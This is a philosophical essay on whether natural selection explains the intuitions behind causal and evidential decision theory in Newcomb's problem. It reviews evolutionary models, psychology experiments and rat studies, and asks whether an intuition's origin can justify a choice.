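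Leong compares the task to recovering the idea of a dog after humans have died out and only their image classifiers remain. Some of the classifiers' behaviour would come from their flaws, but someone who studied enough of them could still learn a lot about what humans meant by "dog". He is interested in the intuitions of ordinary people as well as experts, since experts are more likely to discard intuitions that contradict their theories. He doesn't expect a single correct answer, because people want different things from counterfactuals and could trade them off in different ways.

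One reader doubted that the origin of counterfactual reasoning would explain much about Newcomb's problem. This reader thought that everyone imagines alternatives in the same way, and that people disagree about the boxes because they have different ideas of free will and of the predictor. Leong replied that counterfactuals that only run forwards from the choice seem very different from those that also run back. The reader's point still matters, because selection could explain why people can imagine alternatives without explaining why they demand a consistent world or a fixed past. An evolutionary account needs to explain each of these demands separately.

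### Selection and causal structure

Earlier in 2022, a writer using the name tailcalled described a mechanism in more detail in *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, an essay that won a $1,000 prize from Leong. tailcalled (2022) argues that people made up counterfactuals but that causation is real. The laws of physics work almost equally well in both directions of time, but our universe seems to have started in a highly ordered state and become more disordered since. Very few possible final states would lead back to such an ordered beginning, so tailcalled infers that the universe developed forwards from its starting state. A reader objected that much of this depends on strict determinism, and tailcalled agreed that this was the most likely loophole.

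In every generation, organisms with slightly different DNA reproduce at different rates. A mutation that helps its carriers survive becomes more common because of that effect. Selection therefore responds to real causal structure, although no organism has to understand it. On tailcalled's account, organisms that reason causally reproduce more, which is probably why people think in counterfactuals.

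Mutation works a little like random assignment in a medical trial. Siblings with and without a new mutation are alike, on average, in other respects, so if one group leaves more offspring, the mutation is probably the cause. The demands for a consistent world and a fixed past don't conflict here, because the comparison is between real animals with lawful histories and nobody has to imagine one animal doing two things. But the siblings share a past only up to the mutation. If a neighbour can tell them apart, it may treat them differently before they act.

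That qualification matters for tailcalled's main argument, which is about someone deciding what program to run on a computer. In it, two programs behave alike, except that one follows CDT in more of its decisions. If a program affects the world only through its outputs, then in each decision where the two differ, the one that follows CDT chooses the output with the best expected consequences, so whoever runs it should expect better results. By analogy, a process that selects organisms for what they achieve should produce organisms that act as CDT recommends.

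The argument needs three assumptions, and tailcalled calls none of them realistic:

- The program interacts with the world only through its inputs and outputs.
- It has unlimited computing power.
- Whoever selects the program cares only about the consequences of running it.

If the program's code is also on a public website, other people can read it and predict what the program will do. The program can then face Newcomb-like problems, where tailcalled thinks CDT fails. The best program would probably follow some variant of CDT that handles such leaks.

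A program that can affect the world only through its outputs will do well by choosing acts for their effects. The exception, a program that also reveals in advance what it will do, seems more informative because it resembles animals, whose faces and past behaviour give other animals some idea of what they will do. The mechanism therefore explains why creatures that nobody predicts would treat the past as fixed, but it leaves open what selection would produce in the others.

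### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem that seems to support part of tailcalled's account. They consider an agent that makes observations and then chooses an act. Someone intervenes on the agent's surroundings, for instance by setting a variable to a new value, and tells the agent about the change. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

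If the agent has no regret under any mixture of such changes, then for almost all decision problems of this kind we can reconstruct a causal model from its behaviour alone. The model includes everything that influences the payoff. If the agent has a little regret, we can reconstruct an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a forager can take a safe meal worth 0.5 or try a bush whose fruit is worth 1. The bush never fruits in a drought, and we want to know how often it fruits after rain. We tell the forager that it will rain with probability *p* and that otherwise there will be a drought, and we raise *p* until the forager switches to the bush. If the forager switches at *p* = 0.625, the bush must fruit 80% of the time after rain, because 0.625 ×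 0.8 = 0.5. Richens and Everitt use many such switches to recover the whole causal graph and its probabilities.

This supports the claim that a creature needs some form of causal knowledge to cope with a wide range of changes. But the theorem assumes low regret after every local change to every relevant variable, and presumably no animal has ever been that adaptable. A species whose surroundings rarely change could survive on rules of thumb. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with fewer changes will still have some causal knowledge, though less.

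The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to extend it, since this restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. They count an agent as having learned a causal model if its policy contains the same information as one, even if the agent doesn't imagine any alternatives.

For Newcomb's problem, the theorem's more serious limit is that it assumes the way of evaluating acts that CDT recommends. It defines a policy's expected payoff by an intervention on the decision, and it covers only changes that don't affect the decision itself. It therefore can't show that selection favours this way of evaluating acts. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree that the agent's earlier state causes both the forecast and the choice. They disagree about where in the causal graph the agent should imagine intervening, which an accurate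 causal model doesn't specify.

### From trying things out to imagining them

Leicester (2012), in *Counterfactuals, Belief, and Inquiry by Thought Experiment*, suggests a simpler origin for counterfactual thinking. Thirsty cattle that find one gate to the water closed move along the fence to the next. A rat tries different turns in a maze, and a person with an unfamiliar set of keys tries them until the lock opens. Leicester compares these attempts to unspoken thoughts such as "if I go to the other gate, I may get through". He conjectures that human evolution took a small further step that let people try things out in their heads.

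On this account, counterfactual thinking evolved to solve the problem a person faces at the moment. Leicester counts thoughts about the future as counterfactual, although their "if" clause is only presumed false. People also use counterfactuals to find causes, assign responsibility and avoid repeating mistakes, but he regards these uses as later, secondary benefits.

The account fits quite well with the habit of keeping the past fixed. When cattle move from one gate to another, the field, the fence and the water stay where they are. An animal that tested its options in imagination instead of in reality would do best to keep these things the same. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a player can't try one box and then try both with the same forecast in place.

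Leicester also holds that people start searching for alternatives automatically when they believe there is a problem and stop when they believe they have an answer, which is often too early. This might explain why few people trace an imagined choice back to the brain state it would have required. Someone at a junction can stop searching once they have imagined where the other road leads. But Leicester doesn't discuss Newcomb's problem, and he offers the evolutionary story as a conjecture.

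### What each habit might have been good for

None of these writers explains how both demands could have helped our ancestors. The advantages suggested below for each are speculative.

Keeping the past fixed saves a lot of work. An animal comparing two paths only has to work out what each path leads to, and can ignore what would have made it choose differently. This is presumably harmless in most decisions about where to walk or what to eat, as it is at Leong's junction.

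It also protects the animal from a dangerous mistake. Suppose there is usually no lion in the reeds when antelopes drink, because they tend to notice a faint scent when one is hiding there. An antelope that imagined drinking and carelessly inferred the most likely past would conclude that the reeds were empty. A careful backtracker would remember the scent and avoid the mistake, but only by keeping track of everything influencing its choice. Holding fixed whether a lion is there gives the right answer without this effort.

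Lawful histories are useful when someone needs to know how a situation came about. A forager who falls ill after eating mushrooms and old meat would learn nothing about food by imagining that a miracle restored her health at the last moment. She has to ask what ordinary history would have left her well, and whether she would have eaten the mushrooms in it. If Leicester is right that finding causes was a secondary benefit, the ability may not have evolved for this use, but selection could still have improved it later.

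People also need to imagine lawful histories to understand one another. Someone who thinks "If he were going to attack, he would have stopped smiling by now" is reasoning from a possible act back to the signs that would have come before it. Since the man is still smiling, they can conclude that an attack is less likely. Someone who imagined the attack as starting with a small miracle in the man's brain would not expect any earlier signs, so they could not draw that conclusion.

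People can apply the same reasoning to themselves when others are watching. Someone thinking of cheating a partner may realize that, if she were the kind of person who would do it, the partner would probably have noticed and kept away. Horgan's one-boxer reasons similarly about the predictor. A two-boxer will object that the partner has already decided, but natural selection may still favour those who don't cheat in a population where people read one another.

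### Selection among correlated partners

Brian Skyrms, whose account of deliberation Fusco relies on, found a formal connection between this kind of selection and EDT. His *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) argues that Richard Jeffrey's decision theory is the right framework for evolution when the strategies of interacting individuals are correlated. Like EDT, Jeffrey's theory weights outcomes by their probability conditional on the act.

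Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, explains the idea through animals that meet in pairs. Each animal either cooperates, which costs it something and benefits its partner, or defects. Let the cost be 1 and the benefit 3, and start every animal with 2 units of fitness, meaning expected offspring. An animal's fitness is then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
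|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 1 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

Defecting is 1 unit better whatever the partner does, just as taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever the opaque box contains. If the animals meet at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so defectors do better and cooperation dies out.

Suppose instead that cooperators meet one another more often than defectors meet cooperators. Write P(C | C) for the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates and P(C | D) for the probability that a defector's partner does. Then:

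- a cooperator's average fitness is 1 + 3 × P(C | C);
- a defector's average fitness is 2 + 3 × P(C | D).

Cooperation spreads if 3 × [P(C | C) − P(C | D)] is greater than 1, so the difference in brackets must exceed 1/3. Skyrms calls this difference *R* and writes the general condition as *R* × benefit > cost, which is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. In a simple genetic model, *R* between full siblings is about 1/2 while cooperators are still rare. This exceeds 1/3, so cooperation would spread among animals that mainly meet their siblings.

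EDT's condition for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem has the same form. The benefit is $1,000,000, the cost is $1,000, and *R* is the probability that the box is full given one-boxing minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing when *R* is greater than 0.001.

Skyrms also shows how easily people can go wrong by considering pairings that never occur. In one example, animals meet only their own clones. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a defector who met a cooperator would get 7 and leave the cooperator with 1. A popular shortcut for calculating fitness among relatives adds a share of the partner's fitness to the animal's own. For clones it adds the whole amount, so defecting against a cooperator scores 8 and joint cooperation only 6. This wrongly suggests that defectors would do well in a population of cooperators.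 But clones never meet a different type, so cooperators always get 3, defectors always get 2, and cooperation wins. One-boxers similarly object to considering the $1,001,000 payoff, which nobody ever gets from a perfect predictor.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. In Skyrms's view, the real players in evolutionary game theory are the strategies, which outlast individuals. An animal that cooperates with its sister doesn't cause her to cooperate. The strategy spreads because some of its copies benefit when other copies cooperate. An individual with no interest in spreading its strategy could still gain by defecting.

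Selection also does not favour heeding every correlation. In the smoking lesion case, non-smokers would leave more offspring than smokers because fewer of them carry the gene for cancer. But a new mutation that made people give up smoking, whether or not they carried that gene, would only deprive them of a pleasure. Conditional expectation correctly describes which group is increasing, but a new habit of heeding correlations will spread only if it changes how other individuals behave or which individuals its carriers meet.

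### A worked illustration

The following example is made up to show how selection could favour either habit. Its numbers are invented, and it isn't a published model.

In some encounters, an agent meets a neighbour that can predict its behaviour from its disposition. The neighbour leaves a gift of food worth *B* = 10 if it predicts that the agent will leave some of its own food in return. The prediction is correct with probability *q* = 0.8. The agent has to decide before finding out whether the gift is there. If the agent eats its own food instead of leaving it, it gains *s* = 1, whether or not the neighbour left a gift.

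In other encounters, nobody predicts anything, but a harmless act is correlated with a bad outcome because both have the same cause. An agent that avoids the act because of this correlation loses *c* = 1 and gains nothing.

Compare an agent that honours all correlations with one that always keeps the past fixed. With the neighbour, the agent that honours correlations leaves its food and gets *qB* = 8 on average. The other agent reneges and gets (1 − *q*)*B* + *s* = 3. Honouring is better by

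(2*q* − 1)*B* − *s* = 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

Let *f* be the share of encounters that involve such a neighbour, leaving out any in which the two agents would behave the same way. The disposition to honour correlations spreads if

*f*[(2*q* − 1)*B* − *s*] > (1 − *f*)*c*.

With these numbers, this means 5*f* > 1 − *f*, or *f* > 1/6. If fewer than a sixth of the relevant encounters involve prediction, selection favours always keeping the past fixed.

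The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the neighbour is right only 60% of the time, *f* has to exceed 1/2, and at 55% or less honouring correlations is never an advantage. If an agent could gain from reneging only when the neighbour had trusted it, the advantage of honouring would be 5.8 and the threshold would fall to about 0.15. Nobody knows what *f* was for our ancestors. A high *q* may also be hard to sustain, because agents that looked trustworthy and then reneged would do better than either kind until neighbours learned to spot them.

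### Why a mixture of habits does better

An agent that honours correlations only when somebody is reading it can beat both fixed dispositions. An agent that honours them at random, say half the time, cannot beat the better of the two, because its average payoff always lies between theirs. The table gives the average gain per encounter over an agent that always keeps the past fixed.

| Share of encounters with prediction | Always honours correlations | Honours them only when read | The same, but misjudges 10% of encounters |
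|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.70 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.20 |

The last column assumes that the agent makes mistakes equally often in both kinds of encounter, and that the neighbour forecasts those mistakes as well as anything else. The agent doesn't need to be very good at telling the two kinds apart. Even when only 5% of encounters involve prediction, it does better than an agent that always keeps the past fixed, as long as it misjudges fewer than about 21% of all encounters. But if checking which kind it faced took too much time or energy, one of the simpler habits could do better.

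*The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* gives a similar but more general result about policies that select an action in response to a signal from the environment. The best policy for reproduction selects, for each signal, the action with the highest expected number of offspring given that signal. An organism with such a policy behaves as if it had beliefs about its surroundings and updated them correctly. This supports responding differently to different situations, but it doesn't support EDT, because the policy conditions on what the organism observes rather than on what it does. The result also concerns beliefs about states of nature, such as the weather. A neighbour's forecast depends partly on the organism's policy, so extending the result to the worked example would mean including that effect.

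Selection for this kind of behaviour need not produce two kinds of counterfactual. In the example, an agent that enjoyed repaying its neighbours, and valued this at more than 1 unit, would leave its food even if it always kept the past fixed. Schwarz's proud blackmail victim refuses to pay for a similar reason. Feelings such as loyalty and pride could therefore have produced the behaviour that the example attributes to reasoning about lawful histories. If so, the demand for consistent worlds more likely evolved for finding causes and understanding other people, and people who apply it to their own choices are using it for something it didn't evolve to do.

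Even if selection produced a context-sensitive habit, it isn't obvious which choice that habit would lead to in Newcomb's problem. A closed box on a table resembles the ordinary situations in which it helps to treat the past as fixed. The predictor resembles a neighbour who can tell what someone is like, but the player can't see its face and may never have met it. People would take both boxes if they responded more strongly to the closed box, and one if they responded more strongly to the predictor. Gardner's readers split in roughly this way, although many other explanations would fit their letters equally well.

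## How people and animals reason about choices and their causes

If natural selection gave people the habit of keeping the past fixed, we would expect most people to treat their own choices as interventions in everyday decisions. We would also expect children to start doing this fairly early, and some other animals might do it too. Backtracking should be more common where it would have been useful, such as in working out how something happened or dealing with someone who can tell what we are about to do.

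These predictions are weak, because someone who learned from experience how causes work might form the same habits. But the predictions could still be false. If people regularly chose acts because of mere correlations, or never backtracked, an evolutionary account would have much less to explain.

### Choosing by causes

*Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures* (Nichols and Danks, 2007) describes an earlier experiment by the psychologists York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman. They told some participants that an act caused a desirable outcome, and told others that a hidden common cause produced both the act and the outcome, much as the gene does in the smoking lesion problem. Participants wanted to perform the act when it was a cause, and were comparatively indifferent when it wasn't.

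*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four more experiments. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure of the story, not on the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly. A causal decision theorist would endorse this reasoning. The paper also discusses cases in which people get the causal inference wrong, including self-deception.

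The participants in the earlier experiment read what caused what. Nichols and Danks tested whether people could learn it for themselves and then use it. They asked 48 students at Carnegie Mellon University to act as plant biologists and paid them $1 if they made a flower bloom. Each student first looked through a series of cases:

| Fertilizers applied | Flowers that bloomed, easier task | Flowers that bloomed, harder task |
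|---|---|---|
| Both | 75% | 80% |
| Only the first | 75% | 60% |
| Only the second | 0% | 20% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

In the easier task, 45 students chose the first fertilizer, and in the harder one 39 did. Their explicit judgements were less accurate. On a scale from −100 (always prevents blooming) to 100 (always produces it), they rated the useless fertilizer in the easier task −23 on average, as if it harmed the flowers. People can apparently make good causal choices while describing the causes badly, so what they say would have happened may be an imperfect guide to how they choose.

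This experiment can't show whether the students treated their choices as interventions. The two fertilizers were uncorrelated and there was no hidden cause, so the same choice is best under EDT and CDT. The same is true of a second experiment, in which fertilizer worked by adding nitrogen to the soil. Some students read that they could apply fertilizer for a 60% chance of $3, or nitrogen directly for an 80% chance of $1. Eleven of the 16 chose the fertilizer, which has the higher expected value under both theories. Only experiments with a common cause, like Hagmayer and Sloman's, are relevant to the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

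### Acting to get a good sign

People sometimes choose an act because it would be a good sign. In the first experiment in Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercising. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought the study was about athletics, and the researchers led them to believe that how long they could bear the cold was a sign of their health. Some thought a healthy heart would let them bear it longer after exercise, and others thought it would make them give up sooner. After exercising, the students tended to change how long they kept their arm in the water in whichever direction they thought was healthy.

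Keeping an arm in cold water for longer doesn't make the heart healthier, so the students were making the same mistake as the careless backtracker who gives up smoking to get good news about her genes, though it isn't clear that they thought a deliberate change would be good news. *Effort denial in self-deception* describes a similar experiment, in which women changed how much pain they tolerated when pain tolerance was supposed to be evidence about the future quality of their skin. Their reports of how hard they had tried suggested the opposite of what they had done.

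Its explanation is that people partly believe they freely chose what they did and partly believe that something outside their conscious control produced it. They can then change their behaviour, give more weight to the second belief, and take the result as evidence about themselves.

This resembles the tickle defence. A woman who knows that she is putting up with pain to look healthy learns nothing about her skin by doing so. If she believed that a deliberate effort was as good a sign as an involuntary one, she would not need to deny making it. The denial suggests that people grasp the difference between intervening and observing, even when they act as though they don't.

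Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) similarly propose in *Self-deception requires vagueness* that people can treat their own acts as observations only when the situation is vague enough to leave some doubt about what they are doing. They tested this in four experiments in which participants tracked dots. If they are right, this kind of reasoning should be rare in Newcomb's problem, where it is clear to people whether they are taking one box or two.

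The cold-water result doesn't fit easily with the evolutionary story, because the students endured discomfort and gained nothing. Someone could reply that acting healthy is useful when other people are watching, as the experimenters were. But then the act has an ordinary effect on what the experimenters believe, and CDT might recommend it too.

### Judging what would have happened

Different counterfactuals can lead people to the same choice, so psychologists also ask them directly what would have been the case. They might ask whether a switch would have been off if the lamp it controls had been off, and only a backtracker will say yes.

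In the abstract of a 2014 talk, *Causal Models and Intervention in Counterfactual Reasoning, Decision Making, and Judgment*, Sloman reports that people generally don't treat an imagined effect as evidence about its causes, but that they make exceptions to keep the counterfactual statement true. Downing's example may be one of these exceptions, since anyone who accepts that Jack would help has to imagine that there was no quarrel.

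People usually treat the past as fixed and backtrack in particular contexts, so the evidence from judgements matches the prediction fairly well. But the exception Sloman reports concerns making sense of what someone has said, which has no obvious connection with partners, predators or the other situations in which backtracking might have helped our ancestors.

In 2015, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp published a single psychological model that can also describe both readings. In their model, people imagine an alternative by keeping some background facts as they were and redrawing others according to how likely they usually are. They can then either set the "if" clause from outside, as Pearl does, or treat it as observed evidence about its causes.

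Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem faces a perfect predictor and imagines taking one box. She has a 70% chance of keeping her actual state on Monday, and otherwise redraws it from a population in which half the players are one-boxers. If she treats her choice as set from outside, the opaque box has a 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, chance of being full. If she treats the choice as an observation, the box is certain to be full, because only one-boxers take one box. A model like this can fit people's judgements well without involving evolution. The partial redrawing could come from limited effort, since people can imagine only a few cases and have to take some of them from what usually happens.

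### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

The earliest large sample comes from Gardner's readers, but they had chosen to write in after reading arguments for both sides. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports 652 replies, 74% of them for one-boxing, and also reviews two controlled studies. In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found that 17 of their 19 participants would take one box, but some participants may have thought that their choice could influence the earlier prediction. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to make this less likely by describing the predictor as a computer program that relied on an existing database. Of their 40 participants, 65% still took one box.

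Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people act as if their choice can affect the prediction without really believing that it can. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, they connect it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does. Many of their participants competed when they knew their opponent's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky's explanation is that people who are uncertain often fail to think through each possibility in turn.

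An evidential decision theorist can explain the same choices differently. Once a player knows what her opponent did, her own choice can't be evidence about it, so EDT recommends competing. Before she knows, her cooperation may be evidence that an opponent like her has also cooperated. The choices alone don't favour either explanation.

The two newer experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* used a game show instead of boxes. The host offers the contestant $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without a mistake has already predicted whether she will accept. If it predicted that she would refuse, it has already put $1 million in her bank account. Otherwise, it has put in nothing. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing and accepting to two-boxing.

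In the first experiment, 84.8% of 99 participants refused the $1,000. In the second, only 33.7% of 92 did. The researchers had changed three things:

- They added a sentence saying that the machine collects information about contestants before the show and uses it to make the prediction.
- They asked about the payoffs when the machine is wrong. In the first experiment, they had asked only about the payoffs when it is right.
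- They recruited people through Prolific instead of Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The researchers suspect that the questions had most of the effect, because Shafir and Tversky had included something much like the added sentence and most of their participants still one-boxed. They think people tacitly assume that two very strongly correlated things must be causally connected. Asking what happens when the machine errs reminds people that their choice cannot change whether the money is already in the account, which weakens the assumption.

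This is plausible, but the result can be read another way. The questions in the first experiment covered only outcomes in which the prediction matches the choice, while those in the second also covered the outcomes on which the dominance argument relies. The new questions may have corrected a mistake about causation, or they may have encouraged people to compare worlds with a fixed past, much as the old ones encouraged them to compare consistent worlds. An experiment that changed only the questions would show whether they matter, but not which explanation is right.

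The researchers also excluded more than 70% of the people they recruited in each experiment, mostly for failing checks on attention or understanding. To stay in the second experiment, participants had to say correctly what they would win if a machine with a perfect record made a mistake. People who resisted imagining such a mistake might have been excluded, and they seem especially likely to one-box. The paper doesn't report how many people were excluded for this reason.

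Even without these problems, one-boxing wouldn't show that someone reasons as EDT recommends. The paper discusses an argument by the philosopher Dilip Ninan that anyone facing the boxes should give some small credence to the possibility that the choice affects the money. Let *c* be that credence, and suppose that if there is an effect, one-boxing guarantees the million and two-boxing guarantees an empty box. One-boxing is then worth $999,000 more with probability *c* and $1,000 less with probability 1 − *c*, so CDT recommends it if

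999,000*c* − 1,000(1 − *c*) > 0,

which means that *c* must be above 0.001. A participant who thinks there is a 1% chance that something odd is going on should therefore take one box under either theory.

### What two-boxers would like to learn

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes but would still be pleased to learn that she had taken only one, because she would then almost certainly be rich. Joyce uses this difference between good news and good choices to explain why people feel torn in Newcomb's problem. Researchers tested whether ordinary two-boxers make the same distinction. They asked participants to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen, and to say which choice they would prefer to have made.

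| | Would prefer to learn that they had taken the $1,000 | Would prefer to learn that they had refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Took the $1,000, first experiment | 9 | 6 |
| Refused it, first experiment | 8 | 76 |
| Took the $1,000, second experiment | 56 | 5 |
| Refused it, second experiment | 1 | 30 |

Most two-boxers hoped to learn that they had two-boxed. Some may have wanted to seem consistent, since they had just made their choice, but the result in the second experiment is very lopsided. Joyce's distinction probably isn't what led these people to take the money. They might have kept the past fixed without thinking about it, or just noticed a free $1,000.

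The researchers also looked for a link with *future bias*, the preference for having pains in the past and pleasures in the future. Participants imagined waking up unable to remember whether they had already taken a pill with unpleasant or pleasant side effects, and said which they would prefer to learn. If two-boxing came from a general tendency to disregard the past, two-boxers should have been more future-biased. In the first experiment, 40% of two-boxers and 36% of one-boxers were future-biased, and in the second, 38% and 42% were. With only 15 two-boxers in the first experiment, a modest link could easily have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a strong one, so people who hold the past fixed when they choose evidently don't have to care less about it.

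### Rats and levers

If other animals also treat their acts as interventions, the habit is more likely to be old and less likely to depend on language or schooling. In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann (2006) tested whether rats do this, using 32 male rats in their first experiment. The rats learned by watching and listening that a light led both to a sound and to food. A rat that later hears the sound can infer that the light has probably been on and that food is coming. But if the rat makes the sound itself by pressing a lever, it can't infer anything about the light from the sound, and it shouldn't expect food.

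The rats behaved as if they understood this. They expected food when they simply heard the sound but not when they had produced it, as Leising and colleagues recount in *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats*. If the rats had learned only to associate the sound with food, they should have expected food both times. Blaisdell and his co-authors concluded in *Causal reasoning in rats* that the associative theories of the time couldn't explain the results, but a model like Pearl's could. In such a model, pressing the lever cuts the arrow from the light to the sound.

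Other explanations don't require the rats to understand intervention. A rat that is busy with a lever may have less time to look for food. One way to test this is to train rats on a sound that does lead to food. If they understand intervention, pressing the lever shouldn't make them search less. Blaisdell and colleagues used several kinds of causal model, which makes distraction less likely but doesn't rule out every associative explanation.

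Bowers and Timberlake (2018) raise a different problem, that the original study treated the lever press like any other possible cause. Someone who finds the grass wet and sees that the sprinkler is on has less reason to think it rained, whether or not they turned the sprinkler on themselves. The rats may have been reasoning this way about two possible causes of the sound. That would still be impressive, but it wouldn't show that they treated their own acts differently from other causes.

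Savanah argues in *Can Rats Reason?* that disputes over whether rats reason about causes matter a lot, because such reasoning would imply that rats possess concepts. An evolutionary account can assume something less than concepts, such as a causal model in Richens and Everitt's undemanding sense.

The bigger difficulty is that the rats weren't in a Newcomb-like problem. Nothing suggests that the light influenced when they pressed the lever, so they were right to treat a press as independent of it. A closer test would need something that predicted the presses. Researchers could, for example, monitor a rat's brain and release food into a closed tray only when the activity showed that the rat was about to leave a lever alone. If pressing the lever also delivered a small extra pellet, we could see whether the rat learned to go without it. But a rat that did might only have learned which behaviour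 gets more food, so the test would have to prevent learning by trial and error.

### Selection, learning and culture

These experiments are good evidence that people usually reason about their choices as interventions and sometimes reason from an act back to its causes. They are not evidence that natural selection favoured either habit. Reading, for example, is extremely useful and nearly universal among adults in some countries, but writing is far too recent for people to have evolved to read. Showing that a habit is an adaptation would take evidence about its history or its effect on reproduction, or at least signs that it develops without much relevant experience. The experiments measured none of these.

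Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011) note that psychologists think a successful agent needs representations that mirror the causal structure of the world. This may be true, but an animal could acquire such representations during its own lifetime. Anyone who moves the needle on a barometer soon finds that this doesn't change the weather. After enough such experiences, a person could come to treat their acts as interventions in general, without inheriting a tendency to do so.

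Acting seems to help people learn about causes. In *Learning Causal Structure*, Lagnado and Sloman taught people about a simple causal chain. Those who only observed it treated the possible causes as independent and systematically chose the wrong model. Those who could intervene did better, although their probability judgements stayed close to what they had observed. Young children also learn from their own interventions, and they become more cautious when something else could have produced the effect. But five-year-olds already have years of experience with causes, so we can't tell from this what they learned and what they inherited.

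People could learn to backtrack in much the same way. A child whose parents can usually tell when she is lying has many chances to learn that what she is about to do is connected with how others already treat her. Learning is also compatible with selection, which may have produced the ability to learn such habits but not the habits themselves. The two intuitions would then reflect what worked for each person, and only indirectly what worked for their ancestors.

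Culture probably has some influence too, at least on what people say about Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and about 40% towards two-boxing. In the 2009 survey, which had 931 respondents, the figures were 21% and 31%, and nearly a quarter said they weren't familiar enough with the issue. Philosophers are more inclined to two-box than people in most of the lay samples, and they have usually met the problem alongside arguments for CDT.

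One-boxing is popular on Less Wrong, an online forum about rationality where Yudkowsky has been an influential writer. In the discussion *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, one commenter attributes this to Yudkowsky's forceful arguments for it, whereas most philosophers heard about the problem from somebody else. The commenter adds that the problem seemed like a contrived trick against CDT until they began to think about AIs that could simulate people accurately. This is only one person's opinion, but the commenter changed their mind about the boxes after picturing the predictor differently, which no inherited intuition would explain.

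Cultural influence is hard to measure with the existing samples. Both game-show experiments recruited only US residents, and Nichols and Danks tested students at a single American university. A useful next step would be to give the same problem to people in very different societies and to vary who makes the prediction. If backtracking evolved for dealing with people who know us well, participants should one-box more often when the predictor is an old friend than when it is an equally accurate machine. But people also spend their lives learning how well their friends can predict them, so finding the same difference in young children, or in people who had grown up among machines that predicted them accurately, would be stronger evidence that backtracking evolved this way.

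## Whether the origin of an intuition can tell us what to choose

Suppose new evidence showed that natural selection gave people both the habit of keeping the past fixed and the habit of imagining lawful histories. Someone facing the boxes would then know why she feels torn, but she would still have to decide which habit to follow. Leong hopes the explanation will help with that decision.

The origin of an intuition might tell us what to choose, because philosophers rely heavily on intuition to defend their accounts of counterfactuals. According to Fernandes, the standard approach is to argue that an account matches people's intuitive judgements, or the way English speakers use "would". If the case for an account rests on such judgements, their origin matters.

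### Support, doubt and limits

Learning where a belief came from can make it more credible, which is called *vindication*. Someone who knows the way to the station from walking there every day is probably right about it. The opposite is *debunking*, as when a man finds out that he believes a rumour only because a rival invented it. An origin can also show when to trust a belief. People judge distance partly by how hazy things look, which works in ordinary weather but makes them overestimate distances in fog.

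All three uses apply to both habits:

| | Keeping the past fixed | Imagining lawful histories |
|---|---|---|
| Vindication | The habit worked because acts don't affect the past, so take both boxes | The habit worked because choices have causes that others can detect, so take one box |
| Debunking | The habit only saved effort, so it is no reason to take both boxes | The habit evolved for explaining mishaps and reading other people, so it is no reason to take one box |
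| Limits | Trust it when nobody has acted on a forecast of the choice, which rules out this case | Trust it when somebody has, so take one box |

Vindicating both habits supports both choices. It also doesn't address the dispute, since most one-boxers agree that acts don't affect the past and two-boxers agree that choices have detectable causes. They disagree about which of these facts an agent should use to compare the options. Debunking both habits leaves the agent with two calculations and no reason to prefer either.

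Looking for limits seems more promising, and on the version in the table it favours one-boxing. But a two-boxer can draw the limits differently, using lawful histories to explain and predict, and a fixed past to choose. The evolutionary story fits this division equally well, because the ability to imagine lawful histories may have evolved for finding causes. To decide between the two divisions, we would have to say what it means for a habit to work well for making choices.

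### Reproduction and rational choice

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which need not be good for the individual. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and the habit persists because it protects the bee's relatives. In Skyrms's model, cooperation can spread among siblings even though each cooperator would have done better by defecting against the same partner.

Decision theory has a better answer to this objection than ethics does, because it takes an agent's goals as given and is only about how to pursue them. An animal that badly misjudged the results of its acts would get less food, find fewer mates and be more likely to be eaten. So selection for reproduction also favors being good at achieving goals, whatever they are.

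That is a decent reason to trust both habits in everyday decisions. It doesn't help much with the boxes, where the disposition that makes people rich differs from the act that adds $1,000 to what is already there. The sibling example has the same structure. Selection favours the disposition, but that doesn't show that the individual chose well.

### Ancestors and their predictors

Perhaps nobody in the ancestral environment could predict other people accurately. Selection would then never have acted on how either habit performs in Newcomb-like problems, and our reactions to the boxes would be a poor guide to what we should choose.

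The predictors didn't need to be very accurate, though. In the example with the neighbour, repaying the gift was the better disposition in those encounters whenever the neighbour predicted correctly more than 55% of the time. People who have lived together for years can presumably predict each other that well.

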